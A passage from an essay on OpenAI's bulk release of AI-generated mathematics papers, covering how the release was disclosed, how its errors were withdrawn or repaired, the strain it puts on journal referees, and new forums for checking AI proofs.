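| Publish the prompt and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Did so for ten results |
| Publish the time and cost for every result | Estimated an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for many results |
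| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said that it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Let independent nonprofits decide which follow-up work to fund | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, without saying who would choose them |

OpenAI followed the advice on recording revisions most closely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that every earlier version will remain public, a clear improvement on the PDF from May. However, the owner of a GitHub repository can delete it, so OpenAI's promise is a weaker safeguard than an independent archive.

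The number of attempts is also useful to know. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) calculate in *On mass-produced math* that the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. In May, OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts preceded the unit distance proof, but the May paper included its full prompt. Most of the October results were published without one.

In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) had already argued that mathematicians should demand a detailed account of how AI agents reached a result, as experimental scientists describe their apparatus. A reader objected that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks people to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit replied that the aim is to understand the new tools, not to reproduce each discovery. The account could also help editors decide what to publish, because they could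 treat the answer to a prompt like "solve problem X" differently from original human work.

### How corrections work there

Mistakes were soon found in the repository. OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 further repairs, which they consider normal for frontier research.

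A day is very fast for a withdrawal, and OpenAI gave its reason publicly. But the numbers cover only mistakes noticed in the first four days, so they give a minimum count, not an error rate. A mistake in one manuscript can also affect others. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers depends on two other manuscripts in the same release, so a mistake in either would affect it too.

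Lean proofs limit this risk where they exist. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for about 156 (42%) of the 372 results, while Quanta Magazine reported about a third. They may have counted in different units, or at different times, since OpenAI said it would keep adding formalisations. The repository carries a warning, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

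On 10 October nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the collection matched the original problems. Some are quick to check. The statement about zeros of the Riemann zeta function, for example, takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

Readers have also begun to do some of the sorting that editors do. *OpenAI Math Collection* arranges 103 of the results by subject, mostly theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and marks those with a Lean proof. This helps specialists find relevant papers but does not indicate which ones are worth reading.

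### Separate venues and the shortage of referees

Assigning two referees to each of the 722 manuscripts would require 1,444 reports for a single release. Scientific American reported that editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, described a "huge mess" around AI's useful applications.

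The pressure on journals would grow even if nobody submitted a machine-written proof. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026) imagines a mathematician who devises her own strategy and writes every line of the proof, but finishes in half the time because she uses a model to search the literature, test lemmas and speed up a program. If many mathematicians work this way, journals will receive more papers, but referees will have no more time to review them.

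A company that can generate hundreds of papers also has little need for the professional credit that journals provide. If it submitted them all, unpaid referees would spend time on them while papers by students and junior researchers, who do need the credit, waited longer. This is a strong argument for keeping bulk releases out of the ordinary review queue.

Several people have proposed or built places to publish AI proofs outside journals. Goldman suggests leaving "digested" papers on arXiv and putting raw material on a site called Hexagon. Palomar is a registry for Lean-verified mathematics. Trombetti's ProofForum is a public repository where readers can find gaps, suggest repairs, add references or certify that a proof seems correct, with a visible record of who did what. Trombetti has already posted AI-generated solutions to open problems in group theory without checking every detail,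 partly to see what readers would find. He hopes such a record would also stop research groups from paying for the same computation several times.

MathHelm (2026) is a forum that seven mathematicians founded after the October release. Researchers register under their real names and can comment on a single step or a missing reference without judging the whole paper. Its founding principle is that mathematicians "have no obligation to check AI-generated papers".

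These sites make it easier to share the work of checking proofs, but they do not create more experts. A journal referee has agreed to read a particular paper, while a manuscript on an open forum may wait indefinitely for a reader. Famous problems will probably attract readers, as the unit distance conjecture did, but others may not. AGMAI recommends that companies pay for the work of understanding their results, which would address the shortage of experts more directly.

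Another remedy is to reward the people who do that work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which records the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met in October, recommends curated repositories and credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It also states that authors remain responsible for their claims even after formal or AI-based checking.

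The shortage of referees is a weak reason to keep the unit distance paper out of a journal. The argument is short, specialists have already read it, and several could referee it quickly. The paper belongs on the traditional route by AGMAI's test, because people understand the argument. That route also requires a mathematician to take responsibility for the paper, and nobody at OpenAI has put their name on it.
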